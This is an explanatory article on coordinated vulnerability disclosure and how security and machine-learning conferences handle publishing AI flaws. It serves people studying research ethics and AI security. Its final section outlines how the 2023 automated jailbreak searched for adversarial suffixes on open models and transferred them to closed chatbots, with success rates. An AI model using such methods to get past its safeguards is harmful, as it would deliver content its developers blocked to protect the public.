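# Security venues and the publication and disclosure of AI vulnerabilities

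## How security flaws are disclosed, and why AI flaws fit badly

Vulnerability disclosure is the process of telling others about a security flaw found in a computer system. The finder has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Over about forty years, the computer-security community has developed a fairly stable practice for ordinary software, usually called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the company that makes the product, agrees with it on a period for a fix, and then publishes.

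An AI chatbot may give out instructions that its developer meant to block, or an AI email assistant may obey a stranger's message against its user's interests. Some of the people who find such flaws come from computer security, where researchers customarily report them privately. Others come from machine learning, where researchers publish quickly and openly. Private reporting developed for mistakes in one product that one company can fix, but many AI flaws are not of that kind.

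### The steps for an ordinary bug

Suppose a photo viewer mishandles damaged image files, so that an attacker who sends the right file can run a program on the victim's computer. A researcher discovers the fault, perhaps by feeding the viewer millions of malformed files and watching for crashes. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* covers what should happen next. It is a handbook from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors.

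The researcher writes privately to the vendor, the company that makes the viewer, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the crash. If the vendor does not answer, or if several vendors ship the same faulty code, the researcher can ask CERT/CC to step in. The engineers then confirm the crash by opening the file, and rank the bug against the others awaiting repair.

Both sides keep the flaw secret under an embargo while the engineers write and test a patch. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with every added party and every added week, and that someone else can find the same flaw. Outsiders learn little during this period. In a current case, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reported a flaw to Apple on 30 October 2026. The public table in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* gives the product (macOS Frameworks), the date of the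 report and a deadline of 28 January 2027, but does not describe the flaw.

Once the patch is ready, the vendor releases it with a public advisory. The flaw also gets an entry in CVE, the public register of known vulnerabilities, which the non-profit MITRE started in 1999. Each entry has an identifier made up of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2016-7613, so that a hospital administrator and a maker of scanning software can be sure they mean the same bug. Most entries also have a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, what privileges the attack needs, and how much it harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and services. A score of 7 or more counts as high, and 9 or more as critical.

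Last, the researcher publishes the details in a blog post, paper or conference talk, often with a proof-of-concept exploit (code that triggers the flaw). Some users remain exposed even then. As Willis (2025) of Project Zero points out, a patch that one company passes to another protects nobody until the end user installs it.

### From CERT/CC to the 90-day deadline

DARPA, the American defence research agency, had CERT/CC set up in November 1988, just after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the early internet. The centre has coordinated disclosures ever since, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. In 1993 Scott Chasin, who thought the existing disclosure system was failing, started Bugtraq, a mailing list whose policy was to publish flaws whether or not the vendor had responded.

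This was called full disclosure, and people argued over it for years. Supporters held that customers who don't know about a flaw cannot protect themselves or press for a repair, and that a vendor who faces no publicity has little reason to pay for one. Opponents replied that most users can do nothing without a patch, while an unskilled attacker can do a lot with published instructions. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, attacked the practice as "information anarchy". His side called its alternative "responsible disclosure", which implied that full disclosure was irresponsible, and Microsoft later replaced "responsible" with "coordinated". Coordinated disclosure is now close to a professional norm. CERT/CC's *Ethical Considerations* quotes the ethics guidance of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, which makes it a duty of team members.

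Much of the dispute depended on whether anyone besides the finder and the vendor already knew about the flaw. Waiting does not harm users if no one else knows, but if attackers do, every day of embargo leaves users open to an attack they have not heard of.

Google's Project Zero adopted a disclosure deadline as a compromise. In an FAQ that the team has kept up to date, Project Zero (2019) recounts that its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team therefore began giving vendors 90 days, after which it would publish regardless. By July 2025 it had handled 2,131 reports under this rule and published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors met the deadline 95.5 per cent of the time. These are the team's own figures, and a report from Google may carry more weight than one from an unknown researcher.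 Project Zero concedes that some vendors have put its bugs ahead of other people's.

Project Zero has changed its disclosure rule several times. In 2020, as Security Magazine reported, it began waiting until day 90 to publish a flaw even when a patch came early. From 2021, its *90+30 policy* gave users 30 days to install a patch before it released the details, so a flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77. In November 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that it would publish 90 days after a report, whether or not the flaw was fixed, and would cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Her reason was that language models help attackers find the same bugs sooner and work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so an embargo keeps little secret.

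Three days later, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It cut the company's own disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest. A year earlier, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), from its competitor OpenAI, had set no fixed deadline by default, because OpenAI expected its models to find more complex bugs, which might take longer to fix.

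It is doubtful that vendors can keep up with the shorter deadlines. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, partner organisations used its models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. The researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects that maintainers will "burn out and give up". Some vendors similarly told Project Zero that an impossible deadline would lead companies to stop trying, so it phased in its shorter deadlines.

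These deadlines apply to ordinary bugs that Google and the AI companies find in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* notes that Anthropic's new timelines do not generally cover reports from outsiders to Anthropic. Someone who finds a flaw in Claude therefore gets no 30-day promise from this policy.

### Four kinds of AI flaw

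A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on a very large body of text. Four kinds of attack on these models matter most here, and they differ in who attacks and who is harmed.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who writes an input that makes the model produce output its developer meant to block, such as help with a weapon. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, which makes it far more valuable than one that works on a single question.

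In prompt injection, the user is the victim. An outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and the model reads them and follows them against the user's interest. If the model can send messages or open files, the outsider can act through it with the user's access. This is the closest of the four to a conventional break-in.

Training-data extraction recovers passages from a model's training text. Those passages may contain names, addresses or copyrighted work, so the attack can harm people who have never used the system. Model stealing harms the developer instead. The attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct part of the model or to train an imitation of it.

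### Where the software model strains

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), an early study of this problem from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts from the observation that data shapes a machine-learning model more than a programmer's logic does. An engineer can repair the photo viewer by finding the faulty lines and rewriting them, but a model that gives a forbidden answer has no such lines, and this causes trouble at nearly every step of the usual procedure.

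AI flaws are harder to confirm. The photo viewer crashes whenever it opens the bad file, but a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so an attack may work on only one attempt in ten. A company that tries it twice may conclude that the report is wrong. The same randomness makes a fix harder to judge. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose a fix cuts p from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. An attacker who wants a 90 per cent chance of getting through needed 22 attempts before the fix and needs about 230 after it. That will deter someone typing each attempt by hand, but it will do little to deter someone using a script unless the company notices the attempts and closes the account.

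Next, the finder has to decide whom to tell. Companies train their models by similar methods on overlapping text, so a technique that works on one model may well work on several others. It then also affects every business that has built a product on those models. The same problem arises in ordinary security, where it has never been easy to solve. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors from several makers, Project Zero extended the embargo to 216 days, one of only ten extensions in 2,103 cases. The team generally doesn't share reports with affected third parties, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works across the whole industry therefore has to choose between leaving out some exposed companies and telling so many that the secret is unlikely to hold.

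AI flaws can also be hard to patch. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to harden image classifiers, programs that label pictures, against small alterations that fool them. The winning entry trained on more than a billion additional images, but its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 per cent and the alterations still worked more than half of the time. They also report that OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, and left it in place because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. A defence against one attack can also make another attack easier.

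Developers now have faster options than training a new model from scratch. They can give a finished model a smaller, additional round of training, or add a safety classifier, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs. These mitigations make an attack rarer or harder but don't remove its cause. A classifier that has learned to recognise the reported wording may miss the same request in another language or spread over several messages. Software patches sometimes fail in similar ways, and Project Zero mentions first attempts that were incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability. But software engineers can trace the remaining flaw in the code, whereas AI developers can only test more inputs, and the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited.

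Flaws are even harder to fix once a developer has released a model's weights, because anyone can keep a copy, run it privately and refuse updates. Lohn and Hoffman compared unpatchable models with old versions of Windows, whose continued use left Britain's National Health Service exposed to the WannaCry attack of 2017. The comparison somewhat understates the problem with jailbreaks, because the health service was harmed by its old software and had good reason to replace it, whereas a person who keeps a jailbroken model for harmful purposes wants it to stay as it is.

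CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of security flaws, also fits some AI flaws poorly. It measures damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. It can easily score a prompt injection that sends a user's files to a stranger, but a jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon may do none of these kinds of damage, however dangerous the instructions are.

Existing rules conflict on what a finder should do with a flaw that nobody can properly fix. If a vendor tells Project Zero that it will not issue a patch, the team publishes the details immediately. Lohn and Hoffman report that the British government does not disclose individual flaws in software that is vulnerable by design, because repairing one would bring no security benefit. Lohn and Hoffman wanted more disclosure, to users as well as vendors, so that people could judge the risk they were accepting.

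Their case rested partly on the belief that publishing working attacks on machine-learning systems was less risky than publishing ordinary exploits, because the attacks were brittle. A pattern painted on a missile launcher might hide it from an image classifier in the laboratory but fail in the field as soon as the light changed. That view was reasonable in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, but it fits public chatbots poorly. An attacker already has all the access needed to a public chatbot, attacks it by typing text, and can try again after a failure.

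This also weakens the standard defence of publishing unfixed bugs. Project Zero argues that doing so gives attackers little, because a typical report covers only one link in an attack chain and a patch usually follows soon after the missed deadline. A jailbreak can work on its own for anyone who has the text, and a full patch may never come. Publishing one therefore does more harm than publishing the photo viewer bug. But a long embargo also achieves less, since the vendor may have only a partial filter to offer when it ends.

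Lohn and Hoffman also expected models to be tailored to each user, so that a flaw in one person's copy might not exist in another's, and they expected responsibility for security to shift from vendors towards users. This has largely not happened with hosted chatbots. Millions of people use the same few models on the developers' machines, so a single flaw affects every user of a model, but the developer can also protect them all by adding a classifier, without users installing anything. The forecast fits released weights better, because whoever runs the model has to supply the defences. Their central claim, that patches for such flaws would be slow and partial, describes language models well.

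### What each kind of venue rewards

People who find flaws also want credit or money, and where these come from affects when and how a flaw becomes public. Academic security conferences publish peer-reviewed papers. The main ones are USENIX Security, IEEE Security and Privacy, ACM CCS, NDSS and the newer SaTML, which specialises in machine learning. Their reviewers look for novelty, so a new class of attack counts for much more than another example of an old one. Review takes months, and an embargo can end in that time with little disadvantage to the authors.

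Black Hat and DEF CON, the large practitioner conferences held in Las Vegas each summer, favour live demonstrations. An attack that visibly works on a product the audience uses, such as a named assistant leaking a named person's files, makes a more interesting talk than a general weakness. The date of the talk also serves as a deadline that the vendor knows in advance.

Bug bounties and contests offer a prize. In a bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report flaws within a stated scope, generally only the first person to report each one. The Decoder's *Anthropic tests its "next-generation system for AI safety mitigations"* describes an offer of up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks. The company often has considerable control over what the public learns, though practice varies. Google's *Expanding Transparency* announced that reports submitted from December 2026 that earn $10,000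 or more will become public automatically, at least 30 days after the fix. Google also says it receives fifteen times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, which suggests that several people, or their AI tools, now often find the same flaw.

The main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, also use peer review, but researchers commonly post a paper online before any reviewer has accepted it, often with code so that others can repeat the experiment. Credit tends to go to whoever posts first. Submission rules at both kinds of conference somewhat reduce the incentive to publish quickly, but a researcher who withholds a new attack for 90 days still risks another group posting it before then.

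## What security conferences and machine-learning conferences ask of authors

Conference organisers have some power over how researchers handle a flaw, because they decide which papers to accept. They can reject a paper whose authors never warned the company they attacked, and can require authors to hand over their attack code. USENIX Security, one of the four leading academic security conferences, changed its rules on ethics and code for its 2025, 2026 and 2027 editions. ACM CCS has referred its own authors to USENIX Security's detailed guidance on disclosure.

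### How ethics review began

Until 2013 none of the four conferences mentioned research ethics in its call for papers, the document that tells authors what to submit. Programme committees, which choose the papers, had once been small enough to meet in one room, where members raised ethical concerns. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a paper for ACM CCS 2026, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues reconstruct what happened next from 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms. They also interviewed ten researchers who had chaired a conference committee or track and ten junior researchers, mostly doctoral students.

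An early argument was over whether researchers could infiltrate botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. It led to the Menlo Report of 2012, which set out ethical principles for computing research, such as weighing harms against benefits and respecting people's consent. USENIX Security included one sentence on ethics in its 2013 call for papers. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE Security and Privacy and ACM CCS in 2017.

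A scandal in 2021 pushed the conferences further. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent deliberately flawed code changes to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, without their consent, to see whether the changes would pass review. IEEE Security and Privacy accepted the paper, and the authors withdrew it after an outcry. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university's review board had decided that the work did not involve human subjects. Such boards grew out of medical research, and many of their members know little about computer security.

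IEEE Security and Privacy and USENIX Security set up their own research ethics committees in 2022, and NDSS now has one too. Ordinary reviewers flag a paper that worries them. One or two committee members then read it, ask the authors questions through the submission system, and make a recommendation to the programme chairs, who decide. ACM CCS has no central committee and leaves ethics review to the chairs of its subject tracks.

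An ethics committee therefore sees only the papers that reviewers flag, and only after the research is over. Some of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed feared that reviewers absorbed in technical detail would miss ethical problems. The late timing does less damage for disclosure than for experiments with participants, because authors can still write to a vendor while the paper is under review but cannot undo harm to participants.

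### Compulsory ethics sections at USENIX Security

For its 2025 security symposium, USENIX gave authors an extra page and required them to use it to discuss ethics and code sharing. Authors also had to attest that they had read USENIX's guidance and believed both their research and their plans for publishing it to be ethical.

Many authors missed the new requirement for an ethics section. The conference takes submissions in two cycles a year, and Hantke and colleagues report that it rejected over 20 per cent of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked this section. The programme chairs counted 245 administrative rejections, for breaking the submission rules, in the first cycle and 105 in the second, out of 2,385 submissions over the year. For the second cycle, USENIX spelled out that every paper needed a section titled "Ethics considerations" directly before its references.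 The 20 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects authors overlooking the new requirement and is poor evidence of how many had behaved badly.

For the 2026 edition, USENIX also wanted an appendix of up to one page containing a stakeholder analysis, unless the authors could justify another approach. They had to list everyone the work might affect, including companies, society at large and the research team, and consider the harm that the experiments and publication could do to each. They then had to describe what they had done to reduce those harms and which ones remained. They also had to defend the decision to do the research and, separately, the decision to publish it. USENIX reminded them that leaving finished work unpublished is sometimes the most ethical course.

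For AI attacks, it is useful to separate the decision to do the research from the decision to publish it. A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot from her own account may harm nobody by doing so, but publishing the resulting prompt may be dangerous.

Many security researchers had never written a stakeholder analysis. Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, offered worked examples from their own papers. One concerns a tool that finds flaws in the networking software inside small connected devices. The work directly affects the programmers who maintain that software and the researchers themselves, who face legal and professional risks. It less directly affects the manufacturers who build the software into products, the people who use those products, and the public. The list also includes attackers, who could turn the tool on other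 software. For a jailbreak, a similar list would include the model's developer, the businesses that have built products on the model, and people who have never used a chatbot but could be hurt by someone using its output.

USENIX gave specific advice on testing live services, which applies to most research on commercial chatbots. Authors should consider what their queries cost the provider and whether they could affect other customers, and should look for less risky methods. They cannot justify an experiment merely by saying that others have done the same. They should weigh the risks before breaking a company's terms of service, though USENIX accepts that they may not want to explain this in print. They should also consider team members who have to read disturbing material, and make sure that junior members can refuse. Authors should do all of this even if a university board has approved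 the work.

### The duty to tell the vendor

USENIX's 2025 guidelines stated that researchers should report a flaw to the responsible company as soon as they discover it, unless they have strong reasons for waiting, and USENIX kept this rule for 2026. It reasoned that publishing a flaw before the company knows of it exposes people to attack, but that keeping quiet does too, because an attacker may discover the flaw independently. It added that since the company may need time to respond, every day's delay in telling it prolongs the danger.

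Authors who want to delay disclosing a flaw must show that the delay serves users or the public. USENIX warned in 2026 that it might reject a paper if its authors had neither disclosed the flaw before submission nor made a convincing case for delay. It also told authors to name the parties they had notified and report the outcome.

USENIX's rule is strict about when authors first contact the vendor, but it sets no minimum embargo and does not make publication depend on a fix. In recent calls, IEEE Security and Privacy has treated 45 to 90 days between disclosure and publication as reasonable and has not required authors to contact the vendor before submitting. Someone who finds a flaw a week before the submission deadline could therefore satisfy IEEE Security and Privacy with a plan to notify the vendor, while USENIX Security would expect them to have notified the vendor already.

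USENIX's version suits AI flaws fairly well because it aims to start work on a mitigation early, which is possible even when a complete patch is not. A developer that hears of a jailbreak can at least train a safety classifier on it. For a flaw that affects many organisations, USENIX recommends reporting through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The finder of an industry-wide jailbreak would then not have to contact every developer, although this doesn't settle how many companies can be told before the jailbreak leaks.

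The rule helps less when a model's weights have been released, because the developer cannot update the copies that other people already have. Notifying the developer promptly then protects little beyond future versions, so how much detail the authors publish matters more than when they notify the developer.

### Mere compliance, and the retreat of 2027

More than half of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed said that writing an ethics section made them reflect on their research. One interviewee said they had thought about ethics more for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference. According to the study, a key reason to require the section in every paper is that the papers with the most ethical problems come from authors who do not realise that ethics applies to them.

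Others described treating the section as a formality. Two junior researchers said they copied wording from other papers or had a language model write it. A senior researcher compared this with strict password rules, which reduce security by leading people to reuse passwords. Six interviewees named kinds of work, such as cryptographic studies, that seldom need a long discussion. According to one chair, "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the administrative rejections.

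The interviewees also complained of inconsistency. Half said that individual conferences change their guidelines every year. One had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Authors who disagree with a ruling may conclude that they can simply submit the paper to another conference.

Two interviewees played down that risk, saying that a paper in a lesser venue has little influence and earns little academic credit. This may discourage researchers who care about their careers, but it does not stop an attack from spreading. A working jailbreak is as useful to a criminal in an obscure preprint as in the proceedings of a famous conference, and rejected authors can still post the details themselves.

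The interviewees disagreed less about coordinated disclosure. They regarded it as crucial and as the area where their field has the most experience, but they wanted room for exceptions, such as when a vendor has broken an embargo before or when hardware takes years to redesign. The study cannot show how common these views are, because its 20 participants volunteered to talk about ethics and probably care about it more than most of their colleagues.

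In its preliminary call for 2027, USENIX made the ethics appendix optional, though it still strongly encourages one. Its organisers expect established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis, and want authors and reviewers to save their effort for work with new or substantial risks. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper, can ask for more information, and can recommend rejection. Hantke and colleagues instead recommended keeping the section compulsory but letting authors exempt harmless work through a short checklist. They also want one body to set common standards for all four conferences.

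The change makes the duty to disclose less clear. USENIX points authors to the 2026 guidelines for examples and methods, but its 2027 call does not repeat the warning that papers about flaws withheld from the vendor may be rejected. A committee could still reject such a paper on ethical grounds, but its authors would no longer have to write a page explaining why they had not told the vendor, so a reviewer would have to notice the omission and ask.

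Meanwhile, the stricter rules had spread to other security conferences. The ACM CCS 2026 paper template refers authors to USENIX's 2026 ethics policy for detailed guidance and allows an ethics section outside the page limit. Financial Cryptography and Data Security's 2025 *Ethics and Etiquette* takes or adapts its guidelines, including a section on vulnerability disclosure, from IEEE Security and Privacy's rules.

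### Code that an attacker could use

Security conferences also want other researchers to be able to check a paper's results, which requires access to its artifacts (code, data, models and test scripts). An attack paper's artifacts may include the attack itself, so a rule that promotes good science by asking authors to share artifacts can conflict with the aim of an embargo.

In 2025 USENIX expected authors to make artifacts available by the final version of a paper. In 2026 it moved the deadline up to submission, so that reviewers could use the artifacts to judge the work, and made acceptance conditional on the artifacts staying public. Authors who held something back had to explain why in an "Open Science" appendix. One acceptable reason was to stop people from using an attack before defences were in place.

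The reviewers had to agree with the authors' explanation for withholding material. If they did not, the authors had to supply the material or lose the paper, according to USENIX's separate call for artifacts. The call gave zero-day exploits, attacks on flaws that have no patch yet, as an example of something that authors might have ethical reasons to withhold. Even then, they had to publish whatever was harmless. USENIX suggested two deposits, one open to everyone and one in an archive that releases files only on request, and threatened to withdraw acceptance from authors who restricted access to harmless material.

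A jailbreak paper could follow this model by publishing the code that scores a chatbot's answers and restricting access to the prompts that defeat its safeguards. Other researchers could then check the scoring method on their own prompts. To fully confirm the main result, they would have to apply for the restricted files, and whoever controls the archive would have to decide which applicants to trust.

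USENIX Security has a further, optional stage in which a committee runs a paper's artifacts to see whether they work and reproduce its results. The committee accepts exploits that are still under embargo, but its members must treat them as confidential and may not keep copies. Outsiders can therefore get some assurance that an attack is real without seeing it. However, the committee's badge certifies only that the attack worked during the evaluation, and it may stop working if the developer of a hosted chatbot later changes the model or filters.

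USENIX kept the compulsory Open Science appendix for 2027 and added "adversarial risk" to the grounds for withholding material from the public. It advises authors to give such material to reviewers in confidence and to state which parts will stay private. The new wording fits AI flaws better because some jailbreaks never get a complete fix. The 2026 example was based on the assumption that defences would eventually arrive and end the need for secrecy. Under the 2027 wording, authors who report such jailbreaks can argue that the risk justifies secrecy for as long as it lasts.

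### How long a paper can stay private

Peer review gives vendors time to respond to flaws. Authors had to submit papers to the first cycle of USENIX Security 2027 by 25 August 2026, and final versions are due on 14 January 2027. USENIX puts accepted papers online after that date, so a vendor that first heard of a flaw on the day of submission would have at least 142 days before the paper appeared in the proceedings.

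Authors can also ask for an embargo, in which case USENIX holds the paper until the symposium opens on 11 August 2027, 351 days after the first-cycle submission deadline. Second-cycle papers come out that day even without an embargo. In both cases, the time from submission deadline to publication is much longer than Project Zero's traditional 90 days.

These dates apply only to the official version. Reviewers at USENIX Security do not know who wrote a paper, but authors may still give talks, post a preprint, and report flaws to vendors or to the public during review. USENIX asks only that they not time their publicity so as to reveal their identity to reviewers. If authors had to stay silent to protect their anonymity, vendors would not learn of flaws for months.

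The conference can keep its copy of a paper private, but it does not stop authors from publishing the attack elsewhere, even the day after they submit it. The length of the embargo therefore depends on what they have promised the vendor and on how much they fear that another group will post the attack first.

### Which AI attacks a security conference accepts

USENIX describes USENIX Security as a systems security venue, and in 2026 it told authors that work on machine learning must matter to the wider systems security community. A paper on breaking AI systems can therefore fall outside the conference's scope. The chairs reject out-of-scope papers without sending them to reviewers, a step known as desk rejection.

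USENIX's list of suitable subjects includes jailbreaks, prompt injection, model stealing and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data. Authors must supply a threat model that describes who the attacker is, which parts of the system the attacker can reach, how widely the attack applies and how practical it is. A paper showing that a model makes more mistakes on blurred photographs does not qualify, because nobody is trying to cause the mistakes. The work may qualify if someone blurs the photographs to get past a security camera.

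Reviewers can use a threat model to judge which systems an attack threatens. For example, a jailbreak that requires reading a model's weights directly threatens models whose weights are public, but its authors would have to show that it transfers to a hosted chatbot whose weights are secret. The threat model also helps identify who should receive a report, since it specifies the systems and people at risk.

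The 2026 rules also allow the chairs to desk-reject a paper that contains a prompt injection designed to disrupt the review, such as hidden text meant to influence a reviewer's AI assistant.

Security conferences may desk-reject a jailbreak paper that seems too far from systems security, even if the attack works. The authors can then submit it to a machine-learning conference, where the disclosure rules are different.

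### How machine-learning conferences differ

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR also ask authors about ethics, but their questions grew out of other concerns, including biased systems, private data and the misuse of released models. NeurIPS requires a checklist with every paper, and the 2025 version had 16 questions on subjects from statistical error to the treatment of crowd workers. Authors had to describe any safeguards on data or models with a high risk of misuse, and the guidance suggested presenting defences alongside attacks as one way to limit harm. Authors did not have to state whether they had notified the maker of any system they had broken.

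ICML has required a statement on the paper's wider impact since 2024, and its template supplies a stock sentence for authors who see nothing that needs discussion. The template openly permits the minimal answer that some security researchers give by copying text. Using the stock sentence takes almost no effort when a paper is harmless, but it also makes it easy for careless authors to avoid considering their paper's impact. ICLR's 2025 guidance invited an ethics statement but did not require one.

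Ethics review works similarly in both communities. At NeurIPS, reviewers flag a paper, specialist ethics reviewers comment on it, and the chairs decide. A reviewer could well raise concerns about an undisclosed attack on a commercial product. But a reviewer trained in machine learning, with no rule on vendor notification to apply, is less likely to do so than a security reviewer, whose field has argued about disclosure for decades.

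The greatest practical difference is how long submissions stay secret. ICLR posts submissions on a public website soon after the deadline, without the authors' names, and readers can follow the reviews there. An attack submitted to ICLR becomes public months before the paper can be accepted, so any embargo has to end before submission. NeurIPS keeps submissions confidential until it decides which to accept, then publishes the reviews of accepted papers. Since 2024, IEEE Security and Privacy has published a short summary of the reviewers' reasoning with each accepted paper, which avoids exposing the work early.

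| Question | Security conferences | Machine-learning conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Must authors tell vendors? | USENIX Security (2026): on discovery, or justify the delay. IEEE Security and Privacy: before publication, usually by 45 to 90 days. ACM CCS (2026): refers authors to the USENIX policy. | NeurIPS (2025): not among the checklist questions. |
| Who examines ethics? | Reviewers first, then an ethics committee (USENIX Security, IEEE Security and Privacy, NDSS) or track chairs (ACM CCS). | NeurIPS: reviewers first, then specialist ethics reviewers. |
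| Can a paper stay private? | USENIX Security: until the opening day, at the authors' request. | NeurIPS: during review. ICLR: no, submissions are public. |
| Must authors release code? | USENIX Security: yes, or explain why not. | NeurIPS: encouraged, and authors may decline with a reason. |
| Can outsiders read the reviews? | IEEE Security and Privacy: a summary for accepted papers. | ICLR: yes. NeurIPS: for accepted papers. |

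SaTML, the IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, first met in 2023. Its programme centres on attacks on AI models, so authors do not have to prove that their work is relevant to systems security. It has adopted some of the security community's customs, including papers that organise and reassess a line of earlier work, and public contests in which teams attack and defend models. Its authors and reviewers come from both the security and machine-learning communities, so a reviewer who regards a 90-day embargo as ordinary courtesy may be assigned a paper whose author posted the attack online months earlier.

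### How often authors report telling vendors

Sri Ramulu and colleagues studied what authors do in practice by reading all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024, the year before USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory. They recorded whether each paper discussed ethics and whether it mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Three of the conferences already set out expectations on disclosure in their calls for papers, while ACM CCS gave authors only minimal guidance on ethics.

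They found that 839 papers did not discuss ethics. Of the 315 that did, 270 had a section for it. Technical papers that discussed ethics usually focused on disclosure to the affected parties, and the authors seldom explained how they had weighed harms against benefits. Hantke and colleagues searched papers from the same year for ethics-related terms and found them in 28.3 per cent of those at USENIX Security, 23.0 per cent at IEEE Security and Privacy, 20.7 per cent at NDSS and 16.5 per cent at ACM CCS. ACM CCS, which had the lowest share, also gave the least guidance. Its share may be lower because its rules required less, or because it published fewer papers on subjects that call for an ethical discussion, such as studies of human users.

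Of the 1,154 papers, 257 (22 per cent) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Many of the others contained proofs, new designs or improved tools and had no flaw to report, so the 22 per cent figure does not measure compliance. Measuring compliance would require finding, among papers that describe an attack on a real product, the share whose authors told the product's maker. Sri Ramulu and colleagues did not calculate that share or separate attacks on AI systems from other kinds.

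Neither study covered NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or SaTML, so their figures cannot show whether researchers who publish AI attacks notify companies more often when they publish at a security conference. A fair comparison would also have to match similar attacks. If a prompt injection leaks files from a named company's assistant, that company is the obvious one to notify, but researchers who test a new technique only on an old open model may have nobody useful to tell.

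## The 2023 automated jailbreak paper and the dispute over publishing attacks

Until the summer of 2023, people mostly jailbroke chatbots by hand, writing and testing role-plays and trick questions and sharing the ones that worked. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed how to automate this. Their program produced short pieces of text that, when added to the end of a harmful request, made many chatbots answer it. Some of these chatbots ran on closed models, whose weights the researchers did not have.

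The six authors worked at Carnegie Mellon University, Google DeepMind, Bosch's AI centre and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. They released the paper and their code on 27 July 2023, a few days after warning the companies whose chatbots they had jailbroken.

### How the search worked

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of refusals. Zico Kolter, one of the authors, argued in a talk that December that this training hides the harmful knowledge without removing it. Kolter (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, describes a search for text that gets around the refusal.

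The program starts with a harmful request followed by meaningless filler. It calculates how likely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing. It then tries replacing single pieces of the filler, keeps the replacement that raises this likelihood most, and repeats the process hundreds of times. The search only has to produce an agreeable opening, because a model that has started to agree usually goes on to answer. Testing every replacement would take too long, so the program uses the model's weights to pick promising ones. It therefore needs a model whose weights are public.

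To find a suffix that worked widely, the authors ran the search on 25 harmful requests at once and on up to four open models. They then pasted the resulting suffixes into commercial chatbots. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they had not set out to attack commercial products, but co-author Zifan Wang decided to try ChatGPT.

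Nobody knows for certain why the suffixes transferred. One of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why OpenAI's models were among the easier targets. Kolter thought a more likely cause was that all the models had been trained on similar text, since the suffixes also worked on models unrelated to Vicuna. Keeping a closed model's weights secret was not enough to protect it, because attackers could prepare the attack on another company's open model.

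### Success rates by model

On an open model that the program could examine directly, a single suffix usually worked even for requests that had played no part in the search. It succeeded on 98 per cent of 100 new requests to Vicuna and 84 per cent of those to Meta's Llama 2. For closed models, Zou and colleagues used 388 new requests and obtained these success rates:

| Model | Request alone | Best suffix from one search | At least one of several suffixes |
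|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column describes an attacker who tries suffixes until one works or none are left. The paper counted a reply as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, whether or not its instructions would have worked. For PaLM 2, the paper drew eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any complied, so those figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

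The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 84 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, and Mashable (2023) reported that figure for both. The detailed results show that GPT-4 was considerably harder to break. The attacks almost always failed on Claude 2. The authors suspected that a filter on incoming text had helped, but they still got one of the harmful answers by playing a word game with the chatbot before making the request.

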